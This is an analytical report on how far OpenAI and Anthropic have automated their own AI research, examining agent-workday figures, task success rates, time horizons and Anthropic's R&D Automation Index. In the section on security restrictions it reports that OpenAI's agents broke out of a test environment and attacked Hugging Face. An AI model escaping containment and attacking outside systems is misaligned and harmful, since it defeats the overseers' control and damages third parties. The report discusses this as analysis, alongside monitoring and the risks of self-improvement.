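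In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on large amounts of synthetic data, filtered for quality, and on recordings of people doing long tasks. A note puts the cost of the recordings at $4 billion a year, enough to pay the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers $100 an hour. OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Whether such training would produce near-expert research engineering and passable research taste is an empirical question, and AI 2027 offers little argument either way.

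Kokotajlo and Lifland's own analysis partly supports the doubt, at least about taste. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but checking whether research contributes anything to its field is much harder. They give a 30% probability that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem, which might require new methods, and not just a matter of building better training tasks. That estimate concerns a later step than Agent-2, but if taste is hard to train after coding is solved, it isn't safe to assume that Agent-2's taste will be at the 25th percentile in January 2027.

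The objection only slightly weakens the implied forecast that agents will launch more than half of experiments, because even an improved Agent-1 could pass that mark by submitting enough warm-up runs and parameter sweeps. It would weaken the forecast more from March onward, because copies of Agent-2 do much of the work that leads to Agent-3. The same reader also questioned why Agent-1, which sounded like a marginal improvement on the models of early 2025, should already make algorithmic progress 50% faster. The reader who expected agents to run miscellaneous experiments guessed a 25% speed-up for that stage and about 5% for April 2025, compared with 13% in AI 2027.

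## OpenAI: the research intern promised for September 2026 and the data behind the claim

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named two targets for automating the company's own research: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has published internal data on its progress, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target.

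### How the wording of the target changed

Altman put the targets in writing the day after the livestream, in a post that timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. He called them internal goals, said the intern would run "on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", and warned that OpenAI might "totally fail". On the livestream he had called the September date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki described the intern as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using massive amounts of computing, according to the summary in *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*.

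None of these statements specified which tasks the intern would do, how often it would succeed or how much help it could have. After an interview with Pachocki in March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) gave a more concrete description of an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

The September 2026 post defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is narrower than the March description because "under human direction" has replaced "autonomous", the tasks must be well defined, and only some of them would take a few days. However, the word "intern" arguably implied the first two conditions from the start, since human interns also work under direction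 on problems that someone else has defined.

The October 2025 target was too vague for the later definition to narrow it much. However, OpenAI's September post no longer specifies how many GPUs the intern runs on, and it no longer includes faster research in the definition. OpenAI reports the speed-up separately, as an impression shared by many of its staff and consistent with its data.

A bigger weakness is that the definition doesn't require any particular success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in twenty would arguably meet it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI probably did meet its target as defined, but almost any lab with good coding agents could have made the same claim.

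Some less formal evidence also suggests that the agents are useful at this level. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown works for the company that sells the model, but he has also used it for research himself.

### What an intern can do with an experiment

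Once the researcher has specified the sixteen training runs in the earlier filtering example, carrying them out is a well-defined task. An agent that meets OpenAI's definition could write the filter, submit the runs and report the scores, so it could launch every job without designing the experiment.

The claim therefore implies that OpenAI has agents that can launch experiments at least some of the time, but not that agents launch most of its experiments. It implies almost nothing about whether agents design experiments, because under the definition a person supplies the question. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

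The thread that reproduces Altman's post also includes an October 2025 post by a user called xjdr, who wrote that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now ran most of their experiments. In xjdr's example, an agent managing sixteen parallel runs reported that two longer jobs had crashed and gave the cause it assumed. By number of launches, xjdr had probably already passed the crossover. One enthusiast's experience is weak evidence about a lab with many teams and strict rules for its largest clusters, but it shows that agents had the necessary skill eleven months before OpenAI declared the intern finished.

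### Three agent-workdays for each human one

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Until June, total agent running time had been below total human labor.

Of every 4.1 workdays of combined effort, agents therefore supplied 3.1, or 76%. This figure measures running time, and the agents' share of experiments launched could be much higher or lower. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full agent-workday and no launches, while one that submits a 200-job sweep in two minutes adds 200 launches and 1/240 of an agent-workday. Much of the running time also goes to work that involves no experiment, such as answering technical questions.

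Running time also doesn't measure output. Two agents that spend a day on the same bug and fail to fix it count for two agent-workdays. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work, as Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure better, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

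OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all agent use, so the true running time is somewhat higher.

The figure has since risen. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that, according to the update, each researcher now ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. The August figure has a different denominator. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, which would put agents at 89% of combined running time. That share would be lower if researchers worked longer hours. The same conversion turns the May figure, about 0.5 per calendar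 day, into 0.7 per human workday, which fits OpenAI's statement that before June agents ran for less time than people worked.

### Spending, and who does it

OpenAI also values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges outside customers.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

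The rise is recent. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, OpenAI's chart shows that the median stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 by April and $150 by June, was flat into July and then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess to explain the climb was that staff had gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases its doubling time on a fit to the recent growth.

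Spending on agents can rise without agents launching more experiments. A newer model may cost more per word or write more words for the same task, and a researcher may give agents more debugging. The dollar figures also use list prices, which are not what OpenAI pays to run its own models. If launches did grow at the same rate as spending, the agents' share of launches could grow very fast. With an agent share of 5% and a doubling time of one month, the formula from the first section would put the crossover little more than four months away.

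In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used almost ten times as much as the median researcher. If agent launches are spread as unevenly, agents could submit most of the lab's jobs while the typical researcher still submits most of her own. The opposite could also happen if the heaviest users work on code rather than experiments.

Many researchers now supervise several agents at once, so agents could easily outnumber people as launchers of experiments. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time by mid-October, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. OpenAI's September concurrency figures were daily peaks and included subagents, so a researcher who started one agent that started three others would have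 counted as running four.

In July, OpenAI's Mark Chen told The Information that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as OpenAI spends on hiring them. At October's median, 250 working days of use would cost $600,000 at list prices.

### More experiments per person

The September post includes one direct count of experiments, the number per active experimenter. This number rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that Codex use increased over the same period, but also that the company had much more computing power than in 2025.

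This figure comes closer than any other from OpenAI to measuring the share of experiments launched by agents, but it doesn't separate the jobs that people submitted from those that agents submitted for them. Suppose the average experimenter ran 20 experiments a month in 2025 and runs 30 now (both numbers are invented). If agents submitted only the extra ten, their share is a third. If researchers now work entirely through agents, it is 100%. If people ran the extra ten themselves because the cluster had grown, it could be zero. OpenAI could calculate the share if each job were tagged as submitted by a person or an agent, and its logs may well include such a tag.

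The measure also depends on what OpenAI counts as one experiment and who counts as an active experimenter. If a 200-job sweep counts as 200 experiments, a few researchers with agents could raise the average a lot. If the denominator excludes people who ran no experiments, the average can also rise when fewer people do the same number of runs.

Measures of results have changed less than measures of activity. The Russian report on the November update gives OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. On this index, OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, though the two figures cover different models and periods. Agent running time per researcher, by contrast, rose elevenfold in five months. Research takes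 time to reach a finished model, so much of the summer's extra agent work could not yet have affected the index. Even so, agent activity can evidently grow many times over before the pace of progress changes noticeably.

### Which work the agents get

To see what researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

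This is good evidence that agents have moved into the Run phase, which includes launching and monitoring, but weaker evidence about who makes the decisions. Choosing the next experiment may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of tokens even in a lab where agents made every choice. The low figure is believable because OpenAI also states that people set the priorities.

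Technical help is easier to check against evidence outside the agents' logs. OpenAI's researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments report falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them, though Kahn writes that several teams stopped. If fewer experiments stalled, each person would launch more of them, even if people still submitted every job themselves.

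### How often the agents succeed

For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to a comment in a LessWrong thread about the post, the sample was a random 2% of conversations from 1 January to 31 July 2026.

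Success generally rose from January to July across several categories of task length, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The hours are the time a person would need, not the time the agent took, as Kahn's article says. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to rescuing a failing task, so the figure doesn't show how much work people did.

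The sample ended on 31 July, just as spending began to rise steeply, so the success data behind the September announcement largely predate the models and habits that produced the 3.1 agent-workdays. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the results in either direction. Tasks with clear outcomes, such as fixing a crashed job, may be easier than open-ended analysis. The classifier is itself an AI model and may miss mistakes that a researcher would find a week later.

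The November update is stricter because it counts tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

### Naam's fifteen minutes

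Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, read the September chart much more sceptically. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, took it to show an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, with little growth, meaning that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about that long or less. That reading seems hard to reconcile with an intern that does a few days' work, and with OpenAI's statement that success rates rose.

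The November figures allow a rough check. METR, which popularized time horizons, assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. In October the odds were 0.85 (0.46/0.54) for tasks of two to four hours and 0.54 (0.35/0.65) for tasks of four to eight hours, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and at this rate tasks would have to be about ten times shorter for the odds to rise from 0.85 to 4. The geometric midpoint of the two-to-four-hour category is 2.8 hours, so the success rate would reach 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

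| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's number for the 80% horizon is surprisingly accurate, and so is his claim that it hardly changed. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same seven months, doubling about every five months. OpenAI can therefore truthfully report large gains on long tasks while the 80% horizon stays almost flat.

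One possible explanation is that some short tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. A researcher may have described the task badly or changed her mind, or the cluster may have been down. If such problems spoil nearly a fifth of even the easiest tasks, the 80% horizon will stay short however good the agents become at long ones. METR's test tasks have clear instructions and fixed scoring, so fewer of them fail for these reasons.

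The agreement is partly luck. The two categories lie far from 16 minutes, so small changes in the success rates move the estimate a lot. If October's success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been a little under 10. The September chart also counted tasks that succeeded with human help, while the November figures exclude them. The only safe conclusion is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is minutes rather than hours.

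Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, repeated the exercise with the November data. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, and the trend in AI 2027 is 111 times as long. If the internal horizon is 16 minutes, the benchmark estimate would be about 9 hours and the AI 2027 trend about 30 hours. He finds similar gaps in data from Google. His argument is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a lab can safely hand over, but it doesn't show that agents launch few experiments, because a researcher can hand over a two-minute submission, or a whole sweep with an occasional correction, long before agents are reliable on day-long tasks.

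Extended to the intern's longest tasks, which take three working days (24 hours), the same fit implies a success rate without human help of about 3% in March and 17% in October. These figures are rough because the extrapolation is long, and human help would raise both. But they suggest that when OpenAI made its announcement in September, agents working alone still failed at most three-day tasks.

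### Monitoring a run is easier than launching one

The most relevant result in the November update is the success rate of agents working on their own, broken down by kind of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Their lowest success rate was 25%, for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian report also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

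OpenAI's launching category presumably includes choosing the right code version, filling in the configuration, finding free processors and fixing whatever stops the run from starting, since a person who asks for a launch wants a training run that works. If it covered only sending a command to the scheduler, which any agent with a terminal can do, the figure would be surprisingly low. Launching can evidently be one of the harder steps at a real lab, where the configuration may depend on systems that change every week, even though it looked like the easiest step in the filtering example.

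Agents that succeed at 35% of launching tasks could submit 35% of jobs or 61%, depending on whether their failed attempts reach the scheduler. Suppose researchers give agents 100 launching tasks. Agents succeed at 35, submitting one job per task, and people take over the other 65, also submitting one job per task. If the failed attempts never reached the scheduler, agents submitted 35 of 100 jobs. If each failed attempt submitted one faulty job first, agents submitted 100 of 165, or 61%. Counting the runs that researchers never gave to an agent would lower both shares. An agent that fails often and tries again can have a higher share of launches than a more competent one.

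Researchers have reason to keep large runs for themselves, because a badly configured run on ten thousand processors could waste more than a researcher's annual salary, while a failed test on eight wastes little. With agents succeeding unaided 35% of the time, most labs would probably let them launch small runs freely and check the large ones. Agents would then launch more than half of all experiments well before those experiments used more than half of the compute.

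OpenAI's results by phase fit the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October, and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also lists research judgment and experiment planning among the weaknesses OpenAI's staff see. Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

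### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. This is the closest the company has come to publishing evidence on design. Infobae reports that researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they identified as central to GPT-6 Astra, while models helped implement them. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring gave the same answer for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the update.

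The exception was pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, where researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another reported having come up with the main idea but said it had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

None of these cases clearly counts towards the share by design, which requires an agent to choose both the question and the set-up. They do show a change between two models released about two and a half months apart. They concern only the most important ideas, which are few and which people have good reason to remember as their own. Agents may well have chosen many of the routine experiments around these ideas, for example by deciding which setting to test next, without anyone thinking of that as an idea.

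Researchers disagreed about how long their advantage over agents will last. They said agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. But one pre-training researcher, who believed they were better than agents at picking ideas, had no confidence that this would stay true for long.

The surveys leave little doubt that staff find agents valuable. In one, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. A mid-career engineer is a higher bar than an intern, although one engineer can't work on sixteen tasks at once. In another survey, of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Respondents valued compute more than headcount, which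 fits the argument in AI 2027 that compute becomes scarce once agents supply plenty of labor. These are answers to hypothetical questions.

### How restrictions changed which experiments ran

In July and August 2026, security rules changed what ran on OpenAI's cluster within days, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Besides the container shutdown of 20 July, described in the first section, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

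Some experiments continued on the same model and cluster, but largely for a different purpose. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its risk framework. It then required staff to run the model only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

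These percentages give the rough size of each allocation. If A is Astra's allocation before the new rule and B is the allocation to all other models, Astra lost 0.592A and the others gained 85% of that, or about 0.503A. Since this gain was also 0.172B, B was about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and a week later it had about a tenth. The total allocation fell by only about 2%.

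OpenAI interprets this as substitution, which matches what researchers said about finding other uses for the processors. The effect on the agents' share of experiments depends on who found those uses. If people moved their own runs to older models, the share by compute might hardly have changed. If agents had submitted most of the Astra jobs and people filled the gap, the agents' share would have dropped in a week without any change in what the agents could do. OpenAI doesn't say who submitted the runs before or after.

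Despite the restrictions, experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, and the median researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled between July and late August. One important kind of experiment fell sharply even as overall activity reached a record, and a forecaster who followed only spending would have missed the fall.

The restrictions also changed what people worked on. Documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. The growth was faster after July, as the company hired new staff and existing researchers moved into the area.

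### The target for March 2028

The second target is much closer to a forecast about design. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki said in October 2025 that the 2028 system would be able to complete large-scale research projects independently. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) interpreted this as doing original research from start to finish. Pachocki also joked in the livestream that an automated AI researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI" (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). By March 2026 he was talking to Heaven about "a whole research lab in a data center".

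OpenAI's wording in September 2026 is more modest. It wants an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is making strong progress towards the date. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If OpenAI builds what Kahn describes and uses it widely, agents could design more than half of experiments in 2028. A system that only works under supervision might meet OpenAI's wording even if people still chose every important question, so OpenAI could announce success in March 2028 without agents designing more than half of experiments.

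The success data make the stronger version look difficult to achieve. If the 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026 keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 23 hours, or three working days, in March 2028. An agent that finishes half of all three-day tasks alone would be a very good intern, but it would still be far from able to complete a large research project, which can take a team many months. The trend is estimated from two dates and an AI classifier's judgments, and a new training method or a better way of dividing projects among many agents could easily make progress faster. But the stronger version would require clearly faster progress than in 2026.

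OpenAI may also decide to go more slowly. It says that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. In an essay published the same day as the September data, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are in their monitoring. If he is right, the agents' share in 2028 could depend as much on which experiments OpenAI lets them launch as on which ones they could handle.

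## Anthropic: the share of research work that Claude leads

Anthropic has rated how much of each kind of research work its model Claude does, whereas OpenAI's data cover how long its agents run and how often they finish a task. Anthropic combines the ratings in a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

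"Leads" is level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, one step below full autonomy. The 26% is useful evidence about what share of experiments AI agents design and what share they launch, but it measures neither.

### How Anthropic built the index

To list the work, each week in July 2026 Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments and drew their tasks from Slack and other documents. It sorted the resulting 15,000 or so tasks into 542 categories, which it froze so that later editions of the index would rate the same kinds of work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the categories have several levels of detail, and only 378 are at the finest level. Those 378 contain an average of about 40 sampled tasks each.

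A Claude agent then gathered evidence on how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of the work AI did. A separate Claude model judged the evidence and assigned a level. Suppose one category were testing data filters, as in the earlier example. The agent might find a Slack thread in which a researcher asked whether stricter filtering would help and Claude replied with sixteen finished runs and a plot. The judge would presumably assign AL4. If the thread instead showed the researcher specifying the runs and correcting Claude at each step, AL3 ("collaborates") would fit better.

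Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. That 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so more than 64% of the work was at AL3 and less than 10% was below it.

What "26% of the work" means depends on the weight that each category gets. Imagine a lab with just two kinds of work. Fixing crashed jobs comes up 900 times a month and would take a person ten minutes each time, or 150 hours in all. Planning major experiments comes up 10 times and takes 60 hours each time, or 600 hours. If Claude leads all of the fixing and none of the planning, it leads

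- 50% of the work if both categories count equally;
- 99% if every task counts equally;
- 20% if every hour of human effort counts equally.

All three are reasonable definitions of a share of work, but only the last gives much weight to the large decisions that people still make.

The overall figure also doesn't show how much of the experimental work Claude leads. If choosing and planning experiments made up a tenth of the index, Claude could lead all of that work or none of it and the total could still be 26%. For the most important experiments, Claude's share is probably closer to none than to all. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded from its assessment of the company that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on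 its own.

Agents more likely than not submitted over half of Anthropic's jobs by August 2026, although this is an inference from the levels and Anthropic did not measure it. For launches, the more useful figure is the 90% at AL3 or above, because an agent working at AL3 in the filtering example already submits every job. Launching could fall in the remaining tenth, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of launching tasks. But it would be odd if people still submitted most jobs when Claude did large chunks of nearly everything at Anthropic.

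### How reliable the ratings are

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings were identical 59% of the time and within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members gave identical ratings only 35% of the time.

Claude agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, which can happen if Claude tends to choose the middle rating. Suppose 60% of staff would rate a task AL3, 20% AL2 and 20% AL4. Two staff members picked at random would agree 44% of the time. A judge that answered AL3 without looking at the evidence would agree with a randomly picked staff member 60% of the time and would always be within one level. Claude clearly did more than this, since it put a quarter of the work at AL4. Still, a judge with no insight could score about as well on both checks.

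The headline number depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where the checks are particularly weak. Suppose the true figures for August were 15% at AL4, 75% at AL3 and 10% at lower levels. If the judge wrongly rated a fifth of the AL3 work as AL4 and rated a quarter of the AL4 work too low, the measured AL4 share would be 26%. The judge would still have classified 81% of the work correctly, which is much better than its 59% agreement with staff.

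The February result is somewhat reassuring. A judge that routinely rated a fifth of AL3 work as AL4 would have reported a lot of AL4 in February too, but the actual figure was under 1%. So the judge doesn't give high ratings indiscriminately, but it could still make more mistakes as tasks get closer to the boundary, and many were presumably close to it by August.

Having Claude rate Claude adds a different problem, because the judge can only assess what the records contain. An agent that runs sixteen jobs leaves logs and a written summary that may overstate the agent's part, while the researcher who thought of the question may leave one line in Slack, or nothing. That would push the ratings up. Someone who lets Claude do a whole task and posts the result under her own name without saying so would push them down. Staff who rate their own tasks know about work that wasn't recorded, but their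 35% agreement shows that they don't understand the levels in the same way. Having several people watch the same tasks and rate them separately might give better evidence, but it would be slow and expensive.

Freezing the categories makes results from different months comparable, but the categories become outdated. Anthropic drew them up in July 2026, so the February figure leaves out any kinds of work that staff had stopped doing by then. Later results will leave out new kinds of work, much of which may be human work, such as checking what thousands of agents did overnight. If 30% of research in August 2027 is of kinds that nobody did in July 2026, and people lead all of it, a reported share of 80% would mean that Claude leads only 56% of the total (80% of the remaining 70%).

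### When Claude would lead half

The crossover formula from the first section can also be applied to the index. The odds were 1 to 99 in February (1%) and about 1 to 2.8 in August (26%). That is a 35-fold increase in six months, so the odds doubled about every five weeks. At that pace they would reach 1 to 1, or 50%, in early October 2026. If the February figure was 0.1% instead of 1%, Claude would reach 50% only about three weeks earlier.

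The growth looks less dramatic if the levels are treated as ranges on a continuous scale. Suppose Claude's part in each task can take any value on that scale, and the judge assigns AL4 to values from 3.5 to 4.5. If the values follow a bell curve, the two August figures imply an average of about 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. With the same spread, a February share of 1% implies an average of about 2.3. The average would then have risen by less than one level in six months, at a steady 0.15 levels a month. The share at AL4 would still have gone from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%, because more tasks would have crossed the threshold each month than the month before.

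| Assumption about growth | Date at which Claude leads half |
|---|---|
| Odds double at a constant rate, from 0.1% in February | Mid-September 2026 |
| Odds double at a constant rate, from 1% | Early October 2026 |
| Average level rises steadily, from 1% | Late October 2026 |
| Share rises in a straight line, from 1% | Early February 2027 |

Two points can't show which of these assumptions is right, because each assumption has two adjustable numbers, a starting value and a rate, and so fits both points perfectly. One of the points is also only an upper limit. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's chart plots more points, going back to August 2025. These could help to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one, although the same judge rated all of them against the same July basket.

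There is little reason to expect a smooth curve, because new models arrive at intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Each could have moved dozens of categories to AL4 within weeks, while a month with no new model might have moved hardly any. Policy could also interrupt the trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI a few days before the index came out, and IT之家 notes that the numbers would be expected to change if one happened.

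The blogger thezvi quotes a more cautious extrapolation of Anthropic's data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd projects that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date is later than any in the table, possibly because "leading internal research" is a higher bar than half of the work at AL4.

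Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. A mid-October result would distinguish the extremes fairly well, because the index would be about 53% if the odds kept doubling at the same rate and about 34% if it rose in a straight line. The result would still not show how often Claude's work succeeds. Naam used OpenAI's success rates to challenge benchmark forecasts but made little or no use of Anthropic's data because, he says, Anthropic had not released data of the same detail and quality.

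### Code that people merge and code that they run once

Before Anthropic had an index, its main evidence was the share of its code that Claude wrote. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The company's leadership put the figure at over 90% with scripts and experimental code included, according to The Decoder.

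The wider figure is more relevant to experiments because it includes code that is never merged. For example, a researcher testing a data filter may write a script to set up sixteen runs, use it once and delete it. The wider figure is 90%, compared with 80% for merged code, which implies that Claude writes a higher share of the throwaway code than of the merged code. If there were equal amounts of both, Claude would have to write essentially all of the throwaway code. That is plausible, since a bug in a script that runs once does less harm, but the 90% is only an estimate by the company's leaders.

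Even if Claude wrote a launch script, a researcher may have read it and started the experiment herself, which would make her the submitter. At the time, people still reviewed code before Anthropic merged it, and The Decoder notes that this review had become the new bottleneck. Experimental scripts may skip that review, but the larger the run, the more likely someone is to check the script first.

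According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in code output, but called lines of code a poor proxy and conceded that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled what the increase implies for the speed of research. The conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree with it. One limit raised in the discussion of Kwa's post also matters for experiments. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on reading, thinking and meetings, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding takes no time, she can spend all 40 hours on the rest and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code.

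Eight times as much code therefore can't come just from doing the old projects faster. Either AI has also sped up the reading and thinking, or each project now contains far more code, or a lot of the code has little value. One participant in the discussion, writing about products, suspected that easier coding lets people test more ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, agents would raise the number of experiments launched much more than the number of discoveries.

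### What people decide in a coding session

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions examines more directly who makes the decisions. In those sessions, people did most of the planning and Claude did most of the execution. If the filtering example were divided this way, the researcher would choose the question and perhaps the number of filter strengths. Claude would decide how to write the filter, name the sixteen runs and split them across machines. Claude would make many more decisions than the researcher, but she would still have designed the experiment. A simple count of decisions would therefore be almost as misleading as a count of launches, because one planning decision can determine fifty later ones.

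The study assigns each session to one of nine "work modes" according to its main purpose. Four involve writing or maintaining code: building something new, fixing code, testing code, and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. A fifth, operating software, includes running pipelines and monitoring systems. Understanding an existing system and planning a change are separate modes.

None of these modes measures the number of experiments. A session in which Claude submits sixteen runs and watches them would probably count as operating software. If Claude gave each run to a subagent, the session might count as orchestration. If it first spent three hours writing the filter, the session would probably count as building, and the launches at the end would not be recorded. The share of sessions spent operating software is therefore likely to understate how often Claude launches runs.

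The study also found that coding agents can do more good work for people who know the field better, and that they don't replace that knowledge. This fits a lab in which experienced researchers choose the experiments and agents carry them out, and it gives the lab a reason to keep that arrangement. But most of the users in the study presumably had weaker models and far less computing power than Anthropic's own researchers.

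### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, the agents did about 90,000 workdays of work each day, counting a workday as eight hours, as OpenAI does.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data for the same month. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday come to about 2.2 per researcher per calendar day, assuming a five-day week. At that rate, keeping 30,000 agents running would take about 40,000 researchers, far more than any lab employs. Anthropic's staff may use agents more heavily, but a gap this large suggests that the companies also count differently. Anthropic's 30,000 might include agents that are idle while a training run finishes, as well as each subagent they started.

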